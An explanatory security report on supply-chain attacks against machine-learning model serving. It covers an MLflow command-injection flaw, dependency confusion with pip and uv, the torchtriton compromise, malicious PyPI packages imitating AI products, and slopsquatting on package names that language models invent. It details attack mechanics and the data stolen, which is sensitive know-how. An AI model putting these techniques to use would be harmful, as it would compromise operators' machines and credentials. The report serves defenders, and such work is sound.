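The flaw affected operators who served a model in a container with `env_manager` set to `LOCAL`. MLflow read the dependencies from the model's `python_env.yaml` and pasted the text into a command for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. It did not neutralise the punctuation that separates shell commands, so a malicious file could make the shell run any command the publisher chose, without a malicious package.

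According to an advisory from the security company Aikido (2025), MLflow fixed this by calling pip directly with a list of separate arguments. The shell no longer interprets the text, so the punctuation has no special effect.

The published records disagree about which version contains this fix:

- The description in NVD's *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives 3.8.2.
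- GitHub's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-r23q-823p-vmf7* (2026), gives 3.8.1, as does Aikido.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) gives 3.9.0rc0, a test release.

The vulnerability was fixed in MLflow 3.8.1, whose release notes list a security fix to "prevent command injection via malicious model artifacts". The release history from MLflow (2026) goes straight from 3.8.1 to 3.9.0rc0. GitLab probably started from the nonexistent 3.8.2 and picked the next version that did exist. NVD's later analysis, which GCVE reproduces, also ends the affected range just before 3.8.1, although the description still gives 3.8.2.

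Sources agree less about when the flaw first appeared. NVD lists affected versions starting at 3.8.0, Aikido starts at 2.17.2, and GitHub includes every version before 3.8.1. The CVE description may name 3.8.0 only because that was the current version when someone reported the bug, so operators can't assume that an older release is safe.

MLflow released 3.8.0 on 21 December 2025 and 3.8.1 five days later. Operators who upgraded immediately had the fix about three months before the CVE record appeared.

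The severity scores range from 9.0 to 10.0 on a ten-point scale. Huntr and NVD both give 10.0, assuming the attacker needs no account and no action by anyone else. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) gives 9.0 and rates the impact "Important", because `LOCAL` is not the default and the attacker must either have enough access to deploy the model or trick a user into deploying it. Red Hat's score fits the flaw better, since a malicious file does nothing until a person or an automated system deploys the model. A service that automatically deploys strangers' uploads would come closer to the 10.0 case. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept on 31 March 2026, but no attacks.

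Even after the fix, a publisher can still run code in MLflow 3.8.1 by listing a malicious package. MLflow can't reject all pip options in `python_env.yaml` because the normal file uses `-r requirements.txt` to point to the model's main list of packages.

The bug still mattered because it bypassed pip. If an operator allows packages only from an approved internal index, a model that lists an unapproved package fails to install, but an injected shell command would have run anyway. A patch can fix that kind of mistake, but operators still need a policy about whose models to accept and which packages they may use, because installing software is an intended feature.

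### What the code can reach

Red Hat notes that the injected command runs with the permissions of the user who runs MLflow. Code in a dependency generally runs with the same permissions. On a serving machine, these often give access to cloud credentials. The credentials may be in files or environment variables, or come from the cloud provider's metadata service, a local address that gives programs temporary keys for the machine's role. An attacker can copy such keys and use them elsewhere until they expire or the operator revokes them.

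Many servers also hold a credential for the store from which they download models. An attacker can use even a read-only credential to steal the organisation's other models. If the credential also allows writing, the attacker may be able to replace those models, and other servers will load the altered copies the next time they start.

A package's build code usually finishes before the service takes any requests, so it cannot read them directly, but it can leave behind a startup hook. Code run by that hook or by an import can stay in the serving process, where it can read customers' inputs, copy the model's weights from memory and change the model's answers. Changing answers requires no outgoing connection, so a network block would not prevent it.

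If the operator installs dependencies while building a container image, what malicious code can access depends on when it runs. A malicious `setup.py` runs on the build machine, where it can search for the password used to publish images. Code that runs on import normally runs later, on the serving machine, with access to production keys and customers' requests. A startup hook may run on both machines, because later build steps often start Python too.

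## What is dependency confusion, and how did it reach PyTorch's nightly builds?

Security researcher Alex Birsan noticed that one of PayPal's public projects listed JavaScript dependencies that did not exist on npm, the public index for JavaScript packages. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), these were PayPal's own packages, which the company kept on a private index. Birsan wondered which package an installer would choose if someone published another on npm under the same name.

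At many companies, the installer took the public package instead of the internal one with the same name. Birsan uploaded test packages under companies' internal names to npm, PyPI and the public index for Ruby, and the companies' machines installed them. Several of those machines were inside Apple's internal network, according to AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack*. Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, according to Willison (2021) in *10th February 2021*. Hasnain (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, quotes Birsan, who blames causes ranging from developers' one-off mistakes to misconfigured build servers and calls squatting on internal names "a nearly sure-fire method" of getting into big technology companies' networks.

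He named the attack dependency confusion. The attacker needs only the name of a private package, an account on the public index and a victim whose installer checks both indexes, and does not have to break into the private one.

### How pip chooses between two indexes

Companies with private packages often use `--extra-index-url` to add a private index alongside PyPI, because this lets them install numpy from PyPI and their own code from the company's server without copying public packages across.

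The documentation of pip says that the places it searches have no order of priority. Pip checks them all and takes the best match by version number. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, a proposal to make this safer, breaks the process into steps:

1. Pip lists every file for the package on every index.
2. If the requirements file gives hashes, pip drops the files that don't match them.
3. Pip drops files that don't suit the machine or its Python version.
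4. From what remains, pip's resolver picks the best match, wherever it came from.

By the last step, pip no longer considers which index offered a file. Suppose a company called Acme keeps a package, `acme-features`, on its private index at version 1.4.0. Using Birsan's trick, an attacker registers `acme-features` on PyPI and uploads version 99.0.0. A model's requirements file lists the package by name alone, with no version, and Acme's build machine uses PyPI with the private index as an extra. Pip finds both versions acceptable and installs 99.0.0 because its version number is higher.

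Swapping the two indexes does not help. In *pip install installing from extra-index-url first*, theherk (2016) described a setup with the private index as the main one and PyPI as the extra. The private index had version 2.1.0 of a package, PyPI had version 2.2.0 of an unrelated package with the same name, and when asked for `>=2.0.0`, pip installed the one from PyPI. The name collision was accidental and happened five years before Birsan's demonstration. The project closed the report.

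The attacker's code may run even if pip installs the private package in the end. If 99.0.0 is a source distribution, pip may run its build code to determine its dependencies, then reject it and go back to 1.4.0 because those dependencies conflict with something else on the list.

### uv and conda put their sources in order

uv handles extra indexes differently. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, the documentation from uv's developer, uv consults indexes in a fixed order and stops at the first one that has the package. It considers only the versions there. PyPI normally comes last, including when the user adds a private index with the pip-style `--extra-index-url`. Astral gives dependency confusion as the reason and cites torchtriton, the fake package behind the PyTorch incident.

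With version 1.4.0 on the private index throughout, the two installers behave as follows:

| Requirement | Version on PyPI | pip installs | uv installs by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme-features` | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI | 1.4.0 from the private index |
| `acme-features>=1.4.0` | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI | 1.4.0 from the private index |
| `acme-features<2` | 99.0.0 | 1.4.0 from the private index | 1.4.0 from the private index |
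| `acme-features<2` | 1.99.0 | 1.99.0 from PyPI | 1.4.0 from the private index |
| `acme-features==1.4.0` | 99.0.0 | 1.4.0 from the private index | 1.4.0 from the private index |
| `acme-features==1.4.0` | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 from either | 1.4.0 from the private index |

Users can turn off uv's protection. The `unsafe-best-match` setting pools the versions from every index, much as pip does, and `unsafe-first-match` checks the indexes in order but moves on to the next if the first has no compatible version. Users might reasonably want this when an extra index holds one old copy of a common library, because uv's default then hides every newer version on PyPI.

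uv's default also depends on the private index answering. If that index replies that the user isn't authorised, uv stops searching, which is the safe response. If it replies that the package doesn't exist, uv always carries on to the next index, and no setting changes that. So a private package that someone has deleted or renamed on the company's server becomes available to whoever holds its name on PyPI.

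uv's rule treats the extra index as the trusted one, which is risky when the index address comes from a stranger's model. If a publisher puts `--extra-index-url` in the model's requirements file, uv checks the publisher's server first for every package on the list, including numpy, and installs any acceptable version it finds there. pip would install a fake numpy from that server only if its version number were at least as high as the one on PyPI. Developers can avoid this risk in their own uv projects by marking an index as explicit, so that uv uses it only for packages they have assigned to it. That setting goes in the project's `pyproject.toml`, and a plain requirements file has no equivalent.

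Conda also ranks its channels. Under flexible priority, its long-standing default, conda prefers a package from a higher channel to any version from a lower one, but uses lower channels if it can't otherwise satisfy all the requirements. Under strict priority, conda ignores lower channels' copies of a package whenever a higher channel has a package with the same name.

Neither setting gives a typical MLflow model much protection, because pip still fetches everything in the pip section of `conda.yaml` under its own rule. Channel priority therefore doesn't cover Acme's private package, even though the file name contains "conda". The MLflow function that writes this file also puts any additional channels after `conda-forge`, so a private channel added that way ranks below the public one. This is less dangerous than it would be on PyPI, because conda-forge's volunteers review new packages before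 accepting them, but the private channel should still rank first for a company's private names.

### The proposal to fix this at the index

Pip's behaviour, which the Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 766* calls "version priority", relies on files with the same name and version being interchangeable. *PEP 766* points out that they often aren't, even without an attacker, because some indexes carry builds of a package for special hardware. Under version priority, pip also cannot prefer an index that the user trusts more.

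Stufft argues that an installer can't fix this by always merging indexes or by never merging them. A company's mirror of PyPI offers the same numpy as PyPI, and a project may publish ordinary builds in one place and GPU builds in another. But the two indexes hold unrelated software under the name `acme-features`. The installer can't distinguish these cases by name alone.

His proposal, PEP 708, lets indexes supply the missing information in two ways. An index's operator can declare that a project there "tracks" a project elsewhere, as a mirror would. Or a project's owners can list the "alternate locations" where they publish it, and an installer should accept the list only if every location has a matching one. Otherwise, an attacker could upload `acme-features` to PyPI and declare it to be the same project as Acme's.

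An installer that followed Stufft's recommendations would stop with an error if it found the same package name on two remote indexes and nothing linked the two packages. Users could override this by specifying which index to use for the package. In the worked example, Acme's build would fail instead of installing version 99.0.0. That is a big improvement, although an attacker could still break Acme's builds by registering the name. Stufft also acknowledges that users of a package in torchtriton's position would be stuck until they configured a source or got the clashing package removed.

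PEP 708 was still provisional in 2026, three years after Stufft wrote it. It can't become final until PyPI and at least one other index have implemented it and pip has a working version, which must at first be off by default. The post accepting it in the Python forum thread *PEP 708* explains that the proposal specifies how indexes should publish the data but doesn't require installers to use it, so only a real installer can show that it works. A later participant in the thread suggested that, if no volunteer planned to do the work, it could be added to a list of packaging improvements in need of funding. As of July 2026, pip had no install option for tying a package to one index, so anyone using pip with both a private index and PyPI had to find their own way to prevent dependency confusion.

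### The torchtriton compromise

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, daily test versions of its next release. In late 2022 these attracted more people than usual, because the coming version 2.0 had a new way of compiling models to make them run faster. On graphics cards, that feature relied on OpenAI's compiler, Triton. PyTorch built its own copy of Triton, named the package `torchtriton` and put it on the index that held the nightly builds. As Stufft notes, PyTorch designed that index for use alongside PyPI, and nobody had claimed the name `torchtriton` on PyPI.

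The install command for a Linux nightly build had this form:

```
pip3 install --pre torch torchvision torchaudio \
  --extra-index-url <PyTorch's nightly index>
```

`--pre` tells pip to accept pre-release versions. The command doesn't mention `torchtriton`, which pip installed as a dependency of `torch`, so a user could check every package name in the command without learning about `torchtriton`.

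Somebody then uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to PyPI. According to PyTorch, anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 could have received it. The package had been available for days when the project learned of it at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December. The repair was fast for the holidays; a participant in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* found that the change removing `torchtriton` from PyTorch's code went in about six hours later, at 10:49 pm GMT.

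### What the package took

The fake package put a program, also named `triton`, inside the installed library. When it ran, it collected:

- the machine's name, the current user's name and working directory, and the addresses of its DNS servers, which translate internet names into numerical addresses
- all the environment variables
- `/etc/hosts` and `/etc/passwd`, which list known machines and user accounts
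- the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory
- the user's Git configuration, and the files in `.ssh`, where people keep the private keys that log them in to other machines

The program sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries to a domain the attacker had chosen. Attackers often use DNS to get data past firewalls because nearly every machine needs it, and many networks that restrict web traffic let DNS queries through. PyTorch says the queries used a particular outside DNS server, so a network that forced machines to use its own servers might have blocked them.

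The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, which would have spared almost all model weights but not SSH keys or most configuration files. On a serving machine, the environment variables might well have been the worst loss.

The malicious program ran when Python imported the `triton` module, not when someone installed the package. PyTorch says that this import requires explicit code and isn't PyTorch's default behaviour. When a user in the forum thread asked whether a plain `import torch` would have set the program off, the reply quoted that statement. People who installed a nightly build to try the new compiler, as many had, were more likely to have run the program than those who used the build in the ordinary way, because compiling a model for a graphics card was the kind of work that would import Triton.

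PyTorch provided a one-line Python command to test whether a machine was infected. It located the `triton` library and looked for the malicious file in it, without importing the library. To clean up, PyTorch told users to uninstall `torchtriton` and the three main PyTorch packages, then empty pip's cache, which might still contain a copy of the malicious package.

The attack did not affect users of PyTorch's stable packages. Most production services run stable builds, so the attack did much less damage than a malicious dependency of a stable release would have.

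News reports at the time said the package had been downloaded more than 2,300 times. That figure is not a count of victims, because PyPI's download counts include mirrors and security scanners, one machine can download a package several times, and some people who installed the package never imported it. PyTorch has not said how many machines sent data.

### Was it research?

The package's PyPI page said that it wasn't the real `torchtriton` and had been "uploaded here to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". A user in the PyTorch forum asked whether to believe this and was told that the description was probably misleading.

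There is some reason to believe the claim. Birsan had done the same thing with the names of companies' private packages and had earned a lot of money and respect for it, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not normally label the package as fake. But Birsan's packages sent back only a username, a machine name and a path, which was enough to show a company that it was vulnerable without taking anyone's SSH keys. Whatever the uploader intended, the keys and passwords had left the victims' machines, and the only prudent response was to replace them all.

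### The repair

PyTorch renamed `torchtriton` to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI. It also removed from its index every nightly build that depended on `torchtriton`, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the `torchtriton` name to PyTorch.

PyTorch had to rename the package because someone else owned the old name. The protection came from registering a dummy package as `pytorch-triton` on PyPI, which prevented anyone else from uploading a higher version under that name. The forum thread describes such placeholders as the common approach and says that NVIDIA uses them for its CUDA packages, the libraries that run code on its graphics cards. A placeholder should have a very low version number, because pip chooses the highest version it finds and would install the empty dummy if its number were above the genuine package's.

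### Did PyPI "take precedence"?

According to pip's documentation, pip gives no package index precedence over another. It chooses between files from different indexes mainly by version number. This contradicts PyTorch's explanation of the attack, which was that pip installed the malicious package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own because the PyPI index "takes precedence".

PyTorch's account doesn't give the version of either package. But for pip to have chosen the malicious package when the genuine one was also available, the malicious version must have satisfied the nightly build's requirement and been at least as high as the genuine one. If it was higher, pip was bound to install it. If the two were equal, pip would have treated them as the same software and could have installed either. The uploader could choose any version number PyPI accepts, so these conditions were easy to meet, and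 the result understandably looked to investigators as if PyPI took precedence.

A reader who believes PyTorch's account might put the private index first and PyPI second, but theherk's case shows that the order makes no difference. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, gives a remedy that works for pip, which is to use `--index-url` instead of `--extra-index-url` so that pip never queries PyPI. The private index must then also hold copies of all the public packages needed.

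### How a private name gets into a model package

All of this can happen with an MLflow model. A data scientist at Acme trains a model with `acme-features`, and MLflow infers the requirements. An operator or automated system later installs them with pip, perhaps on a machine that uses different package indexes.

MLflow warns users if it couldn't find certain packages on PyPI as of a given date, and says they must install those packages manually if they really aren't there. In a support note, Databricks (2024) interprets this to mean that MLflow leaves such packages out of `requirements.txt`. Databricks gives the example of `spark-xgboost`, which it tells users to copy from GitHub and install manually.

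The code in MLflow's 2.x releases doesn't support this. The function that prints the warning compares the inferred names with its list of PyPI names, but it returns all of them, including those not on the list, each pinned to the version on the developer's machine. So Acme's file will contain `acme-features==1.4.0` whether or not the warning appears. Developers can check their own release by logging a model and opening the file.

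Leaving the name out would not have removed the risk. The served model would fail because Python can't find `acme_features`, and an operator in a hurry is quite likely to run `pip install acme-features`. That command doesn't specify a version, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

MLflow's warning can be out of date because MLflow compares package names with a saved list that comes with the software, without checking PyPI itself. The note's example, published in January 2024, reads "as of 2022-12-21". If an attacker registers `acme-features` today, MLflow will keep reporting the name as missing until Acme installs a release with a newer list. The warning will then disappear, and a developer could easily take that as good news, even though it disappeared because a stranger now owns the name.

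Some developers write the requirements list themselves, and those lists can be less secure. In *how to load private python package when loading a mlflow model*, Yadav shows a model's requirements file with an `--extra-index-url` line and a private package with no version, a setup similar to that of PyTorch's nightly builds. The package wouldn't install during serving because pip couldn't log in to the private index. One workaround Yadav found was to put the access token in the index's URL, which works but lets anyone who can read the model read the token. Databricks advises developers to record exact versions when they add requirements, which would at least have fixed the missing version.

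### What MLflow copies from uv.lock

If Acme's developer uses a uv project, the list that MLflow exports from `uv.lock` starts with the address of the private index:

```
--extra-index-url <Acme's private index>
acme-features==1.4.0
numpy==1.24.3
scikit-learn==1.3.2
```

MLflow includes the private index's address because a serving machine needs it to find `acme-features`. But the developer made the lockfile with uv, which checks the private index first and stops if it finds the package there. MLflow's default environment manager installs the list with pip, which considers packages from both the private index and PyPI, so the developer's protection against dependency confusion is lost. An operator can restore uv's ordering by choosing MLflow's `uv` environment manager, because uv checks an `--extra-index-url` before PyPI.

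The exported list pins every transitive dependency to an exact version, so an attacker gains nothing by uploading version 99.0.0 of `acme-features`. An upload numbered 1.4.0 could work, however, and that number is in the file. If Acme publishes the model, or shares it with a customer who does, it reveals the private package's name and exact version, and the address of the internal index, which is more than Birsan had when he started.

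MLflow's separate locking option can lose the index address. It passes the requirements to `uv pip compile`, which leaves index addresses out of its output by default, and MLflow doesn't change that default. MLflow keeps the original lines only as comments, which pip ignores. A model locked this way may list the right version of `acme-features` without the address of the index that hosts it. The serving machine will then use its own settings, and if those include only PyPI, pip will look for Acme's private package only there.

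### When an exact pin is enough

Pinning an exact version stops the simplest attack, in which the attacker publishes a package with a huge version number. That alone makes a pin worth having, because an attacker who has learned a private package's name from an error message or a stray configuration file often won't know the version.

Pinning an exact version doesn't settle which index supplies the file. If both indexes have version 1.4.0, pip's documentation says that any source is acceptable. theherk reported in 2016 that an exact pin made pip respect the order of the indexes, but pip replaced its dependency resolver in 2020 and its documentation doesn't guarantee that order. An attacker can also influence the choice, because pip prefers a wheel to a source distribution of the same version. If Acme's index offers only source, pip will probably choose the attacker's wheel on PyPI.

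The version pin gives the least protection when pip can't reach the private index. Astral explains that `uv.lock` never contains passwords, so the index addresses MLflow copies from it don't either, and the serving machine needs its own login. Without one, pip reports the failure and continues with the indexes it can reach. If PyPI has a copy of version 1.4.0, pip installs that. If it doesn't, the build fails harmlessly, but a team that regularly dismisses this failure as a nuisance can be compromised by anyone who uploads a matching package to PyPI.

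Some private indexes can cause the same problem on their own. Astral warns that GitLab's index, for example, forwards requests that lack a login to a public index such as PyPI, so an installer pointed at the company's server gets a public package instead. uv has a setting, `authenticate = "always"`, that makes it look for a login before sending any request.

A pin also covers only the package it names. Suppose `acme-features` needs a second private package, `acme-utils`, at version 1.0 or later. MLflow's default requirements file doesn't list `acme-utils`, so the installer will choose a public version 99.0.0 over the private one. The attack on the nightly builds worked the same way. Users asked for `torch`, and the malicious package was one of its dependencies. A complete list, from `uv.lock` or MLflow's locking option, pins these indirect dependencies too.

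A local version label makes a stronger pin. The label follows a plus sign, as in `1.4.0+acme`, and PyPI refuses uploads that have one, so no file on PyPI can match the requirement `acme-features==1.4.0+acme`. Unfortunately, MLflow strips these labels when it infers requirements, so that pip can find packages such as PyTorch, whose labelled GPU builds aren't on PyPI. Acme's pin becomes `acme-features==1.4.0`, which a file on PyPI can match. Pip still chooses the labelled version if both are available, because a label makes a version rank slightly higher, but on a machine with access only to PyPI, it installs the attacker's version. An export from `uv.lock` keeps the label unless the developer's list also contains the plain version.

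Hashes would settle the matter in all these cases, since a stranger's file can't match the hash of Acme's.

### When a reserved name is better

Registering `acme-features` on PyPI protects builds that a pin doesn't. It works when the requirement is a bare name, when a machine has lost its login to the private index, and when an operator outside the company doesn't know about that index. At worst, pip installs Acme's own empty placeholder and the model fails to load. Registration also protects models that Acme logged years ago and can't conveniently change. PyTorch could not do the same for people who already had the old nightly builds.

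Acme has to reserve every private name before somebody else does, including names like `acme-utils` that appear in no model's requirements file. Registration also makes the names public, but that hardly matters once Acme owns them. Stufft notes that registering a name isn't always possible, because the name may be too generic or the index may have rules against registering names just to hold them. A placeholder on PyPI also doesn't protect against packages from a different index that a model's publisher has added to the requirements file.

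A company that already runs a private mirror for all its packages, public and private, can skip most of these defenses, as long as a model's requirements file can't add PyPI back with an `--extra-index-url` line. For everyone else who shares models that import private code, reserving the package names on PyPI takes little effort and should come first. Pinning exact versions for the whole dependency tree is still worthwhile, if only because it keeps the model's numpy and scipy versions from changing.

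## Which fake packages have been aimed at people who run models?

The torchtriton attacker used the name of a package that PyTorch's nightly builds already depended on. Typosquatters usually rely on people's mistakes, so they pick names close to those of popular packages. *Over 100 Malicious Packages Target Popular ML PyPi Libraries* describes a wave that the security company Mend.io detected on 28 March 2024, with names such as `PyToich` and `Matplotltib`. Veracode, another security company, counted over 500 such names in a campaign against libraries that included TensorFlow. Some were variations on `pytorch`, although PyTorch's package is named `torch`. Others were variations on `requirements`, possibly to catch people who forget the `-r` in `pip install -r requirements`.

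Attackers have since imitated particular AI companies and products too.

### The DeepSeek clients

On 29 January 2025, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for its R1 model, a PyPI user called bvk uploaded two packages named `deepseeek` and `deepseekai`. The account dated from June 2023 and had no other activity. According to Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, both packages collected environment variables and details about the user and computer, then sent them to Pipedream, a legitimate service for connecting programs. Comments in the code suggested that the attacker had written it with an AI assistant.

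Positive Technologies, a security company, found the packages with a service that scans new uploads. `deepseeek` appeared at 15:52 UTC and `deepseekai` at 16:13. PyPI quarantined both at 16:21, so the first was available for about 29 minutes and the second for about 8.

The code ran only when someone typed the package's name as a command. A serving tool that installed either package from a model's requirements file would not have run the code, but a developer trying a new DeepSeek client by hand easily could have.

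### The Alibaba packages

On 19 May 2025, three packages appeared on PyPI: `ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk` and `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`. The attacker described them as a development kit for the AI labs of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, but ReversingLabs, a security company, found no such kit in them. Two of the three contained a PyTorch model file, which is essentially a zipped pickle file, and the attacker had hidden the malicious code in it. All three packages were gone within 24 hours.

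The code took the user's name, the machine's network address and the contents of `.gitconfig`. It also read the name of the victim's organisation from the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, so ReversingLabs thinks the targets were probably developers in China. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) adds that the data went to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, where the traffic would have looked less suspicious.

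The code that loaded the model was in `__init__.py`, which Python normally runs when a package is imported. OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), a record in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also lists import as the trigger. ReversingLabs, however, says the model loads as soon as someone installs the package.

Security tools were only starting to scan model files for malicious code, and ReversingLabs credits its find to recent improvements in how its scanner unpacks these files. Accepting only safetensors weights would not have protected an operator, because the dangerous pickle file came with the dependency.

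### Cases from 2026

OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026), an entry dated 25 October, describes a cruder attack. Version 1.4.3 of `nebulallm` changes the install step in `setup.py` to download and run a script written in JScript, a Microsoft scripting language. The script downloads a malicious DLL, a Windows program library. The entry classifies the package as a typosquat but doesn't give the name of the package it imitates, a download count, the time it was online or a list of stolen data.

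JScript and DLLs are specific to Windows, and most model servers run Linux. Most servers would also have been protected from `easyaillm`, a June package that tried to download and run a Windows program during installation. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5756* (2026), the attacker's mistakes also stopped the download from working. The same campaign included `llamagenerator` (OSV's *MAL-2026-5771* (2026)), `llmfree` (OSV's *MAL-2026-5796* (2026)) and `pyptllm` (OSV's *MAL-2026-5821* (2026)). Another June package, `extra-huggingface`, contained a remote-access agent, which lets an attacker send the machine commands remotely. OSV's *MAL-2026-6489* (2026) lists only a Windows wheel for it.

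Two other packages were more dangerous to a server. `vllm-plugins`, whose name suggests an add-on for the model server vLLM, sent out environment variables during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-844* (2026) classifies it as a probable security test that collects more data than necessary. `nhmpy`, one letter away from `numpy`, ran whenever Python started. Corgea's *Malicious code in nhmpy (PyPI)* (2026) reports that it gathered API keys and package-index passwords, then tried to use the passwords to publish infected packages.

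Korolevski (2026), in *hermes-px*, describes `hermes-px`, a package that stole users' conversations with a language model. It copied the interface of OpenAI's Python library and offered free, anonymous access to the model through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. It got its answers from a Tunisian university's private chatbot without permission. It also sent every prompt and answer to the attacker's database over the user's ordinary connection instead of Tor, which revealed the user's real address. SafeDep's *Malicious hermes-px on PyPI Steals AI Conversations* dates all four versions to a 46-minute period on 3 April. Testing a model with `mlflow models predict` would probably not reveal a package like this, because it works as documented.

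In July, an attacker copied a speech-recognition package from Alibaba's Qwen team under the name `qwen-asr-pvt`. The attacker changed every import of `transformers`, Hugging Face's model library, to `transformers4576`, and listed that package as a dependency without specifying a version. OSV's *MAL-2026-10690* (2026) doesn't describe a payload in `transformers4576`, but its owner could have added one at any time. Someone reviewing `qwen-asr-pvt` alone would have seen mostly genuine Qwen code.

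| Package | Apparent identity | Date | When the code ran | Installed on a Linux server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deepseeek`, `deepseekai` | DeepSeek client | 29 January 2025 | When a user typed a command | Nothing until someone types it |
| `ai-labs-snippets-sdk` and two others | Alibaba development kit | 19 May 2025 | On import | Nothing until a program imports it |
| `vllm-plugins` | vLLM add-on | February 2026 | During installation | Sends out environment variables |
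| `hermes-px` | OpenAI-compatible client | 3 April 2026 | On each request | Nothing until a program sends a prompt |
| `nhmpy` | numpy | 2026 | When Python started | Steals credentials at the next start |
| `easyaillm` | Language-model tool | June 2026 | During installation | Fails, as the program is for Windows |
| `extra-huggingface` | Hugging Face tool | June 2026 | When a user started it | Pip finds no suitable wheel |
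| `qwen-asr-pvt` | Qwen speech package | July 2026 | Through `transformers4576` | Depends on what that package contains |
| `nebulallm` | Unknown | October 2026 | During installation | Fails, as the script is for Windows |

Most of these attackers seem to have targeted developers' own computers. That gives operators little protection, since attackers can easily change a Windows payload to a Linux one.

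### What download counts show

The two DeepSeek packages were downloaded 222 times, but the number of victims is almost certainly far lower. Positive Technologies published PyPI's breakdown of the downloads by tool, in which pip accounts for only 18. Another 18 came from bandersnatch, a program that copies PyPI to mirrors, and the remaining 186 came from web browsers, a Python library for fetching web pages, and other tools. Some of those 186 may have been real installations through another installer, and some of the pip downloads may have come from scanners.

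ReversingLabs estimates that the Alibaba packages were downloaded about 1,600 times, far more than the DeepSeek packages. But that total covers 16 malicious releases, so the average is about 100 downloads per release, compared with 111 for each DeepSeek package. Mirrors and scanners fetch new releases automatically, and the similar averages suggest that these automatic downloads made up much of both totals. Two cases can't prove this, but an attacker may be able to raise a package's download count just by uploading more versions.

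The counts can also be too low. A company's mirror may download a package once and pass it to hundreds of machines, and PyPI would count only one download.

### How a fake name gets into a model's file

The simplest way to install the wrong package is through a typing error. In May 2026 a genuine package called OpenIRF correctly listed `tqdm`, a progress-bar library, in its `requirements.txt`, but its `pyproject.toml` listed `tdqm`, which belongs to somebody else. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4761* (2026), anyone who installed OpenIRF also got `tdqm`. OSV withdrew the malware record a week later. An analyst who screens PyPI uploads explains in CERT.at's *How typosquatting tricked me (a bit)* (2025) that such errors are hard to see because people read the name they expect.

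MLflow avoids most typing errors in its inferred lists because it takes the names from packages already installed. A publisher who writes a `requirements.txt` by hand for SageMaker or Hugging Face doesn't have this protection.

People also copy import names into the requirements file. Code that uses Pillow, an image library, imports `PIL`, and code that uses scikit-image imports `skimage`. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that `pil`, `skimage` and `faiss` all exist on PyPI as separate packages, so listing the import name can install an unintended package instead of failing. They call these packages low-quality lookalikes, but their classifier relies mainly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub, so the label isn't evidence of malware.

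Mistakes spread when people copy installation instructions. Language models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist, so the researcher Bar Lanyado registered the name with an empty package. The package had over 30,000 downloads within three months. Alibaba had put the same name in the instructions for one of its public projects, and Aikido considers the company lucky that Lanyado registered the name before an attacker did.

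A malicious publisher can also list a lookalike package on purpose. A reviewer is more likely to question a strange web address than a familiar-looking name, although linking to a file on the publisher's own server would be easier. If anyone notices the lookalike, the publisher can call it a typo, and OpenIRF shows that such typos happen.

### Names invented by coding models

A language model made up the package name `huggingface-cli`. Registering such names to attack people who trust the model's advice is called slopsquatting. In Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, a program that ChatGPT wrote stopped with an error, and ChatGPT suggested installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix it. No such package existed, so the installation failed harmlessly. An operator whose served model stops with "module not found" could easily get similar advice.

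In the standard measurement, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models available by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered almost 40,000 of the original programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements and checked them against the live package indexes.

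Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names were invented, or 4.4% to 6.0% for Python alone. The lowest rate is almost the same as the lowest from 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as the commercial ones, at 4.8%. The questions come from the earlier study and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov also didn't test coding agents that can search a package index before they answer.

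A package's import name can differ from the name used to install it, which can inflate measured rates of invented packages. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import statements as invented packages, and fixing this along with smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Raj and Sahu's detector still flagged names on 28.7% of 300 prompts after Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, had used its retry. Their study probably also counts correct imports, since 36 of its 179 flags were for `pil`, and importing `PIL` is the correct way to use Pillow. About a third of the prompts were also designed to provoke mistakes.

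An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after roughly six months and found that 25, or about 1%, had been registered. At least one of these packages, on npm, contained malware. If about one suggested Python name in 20 is invented and one invented name in 100 gets registered, roughly one suggested name in 2,000 leads to a stranger's package, which may well be harmless.

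Attackers can beat that average by choosing names that models repeat. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for Python. PyPI limits this by prohibiting some names, but its security team told Churilov that 41 Python names from an earlier version of the list could still be registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before PyPI or npm removed them.

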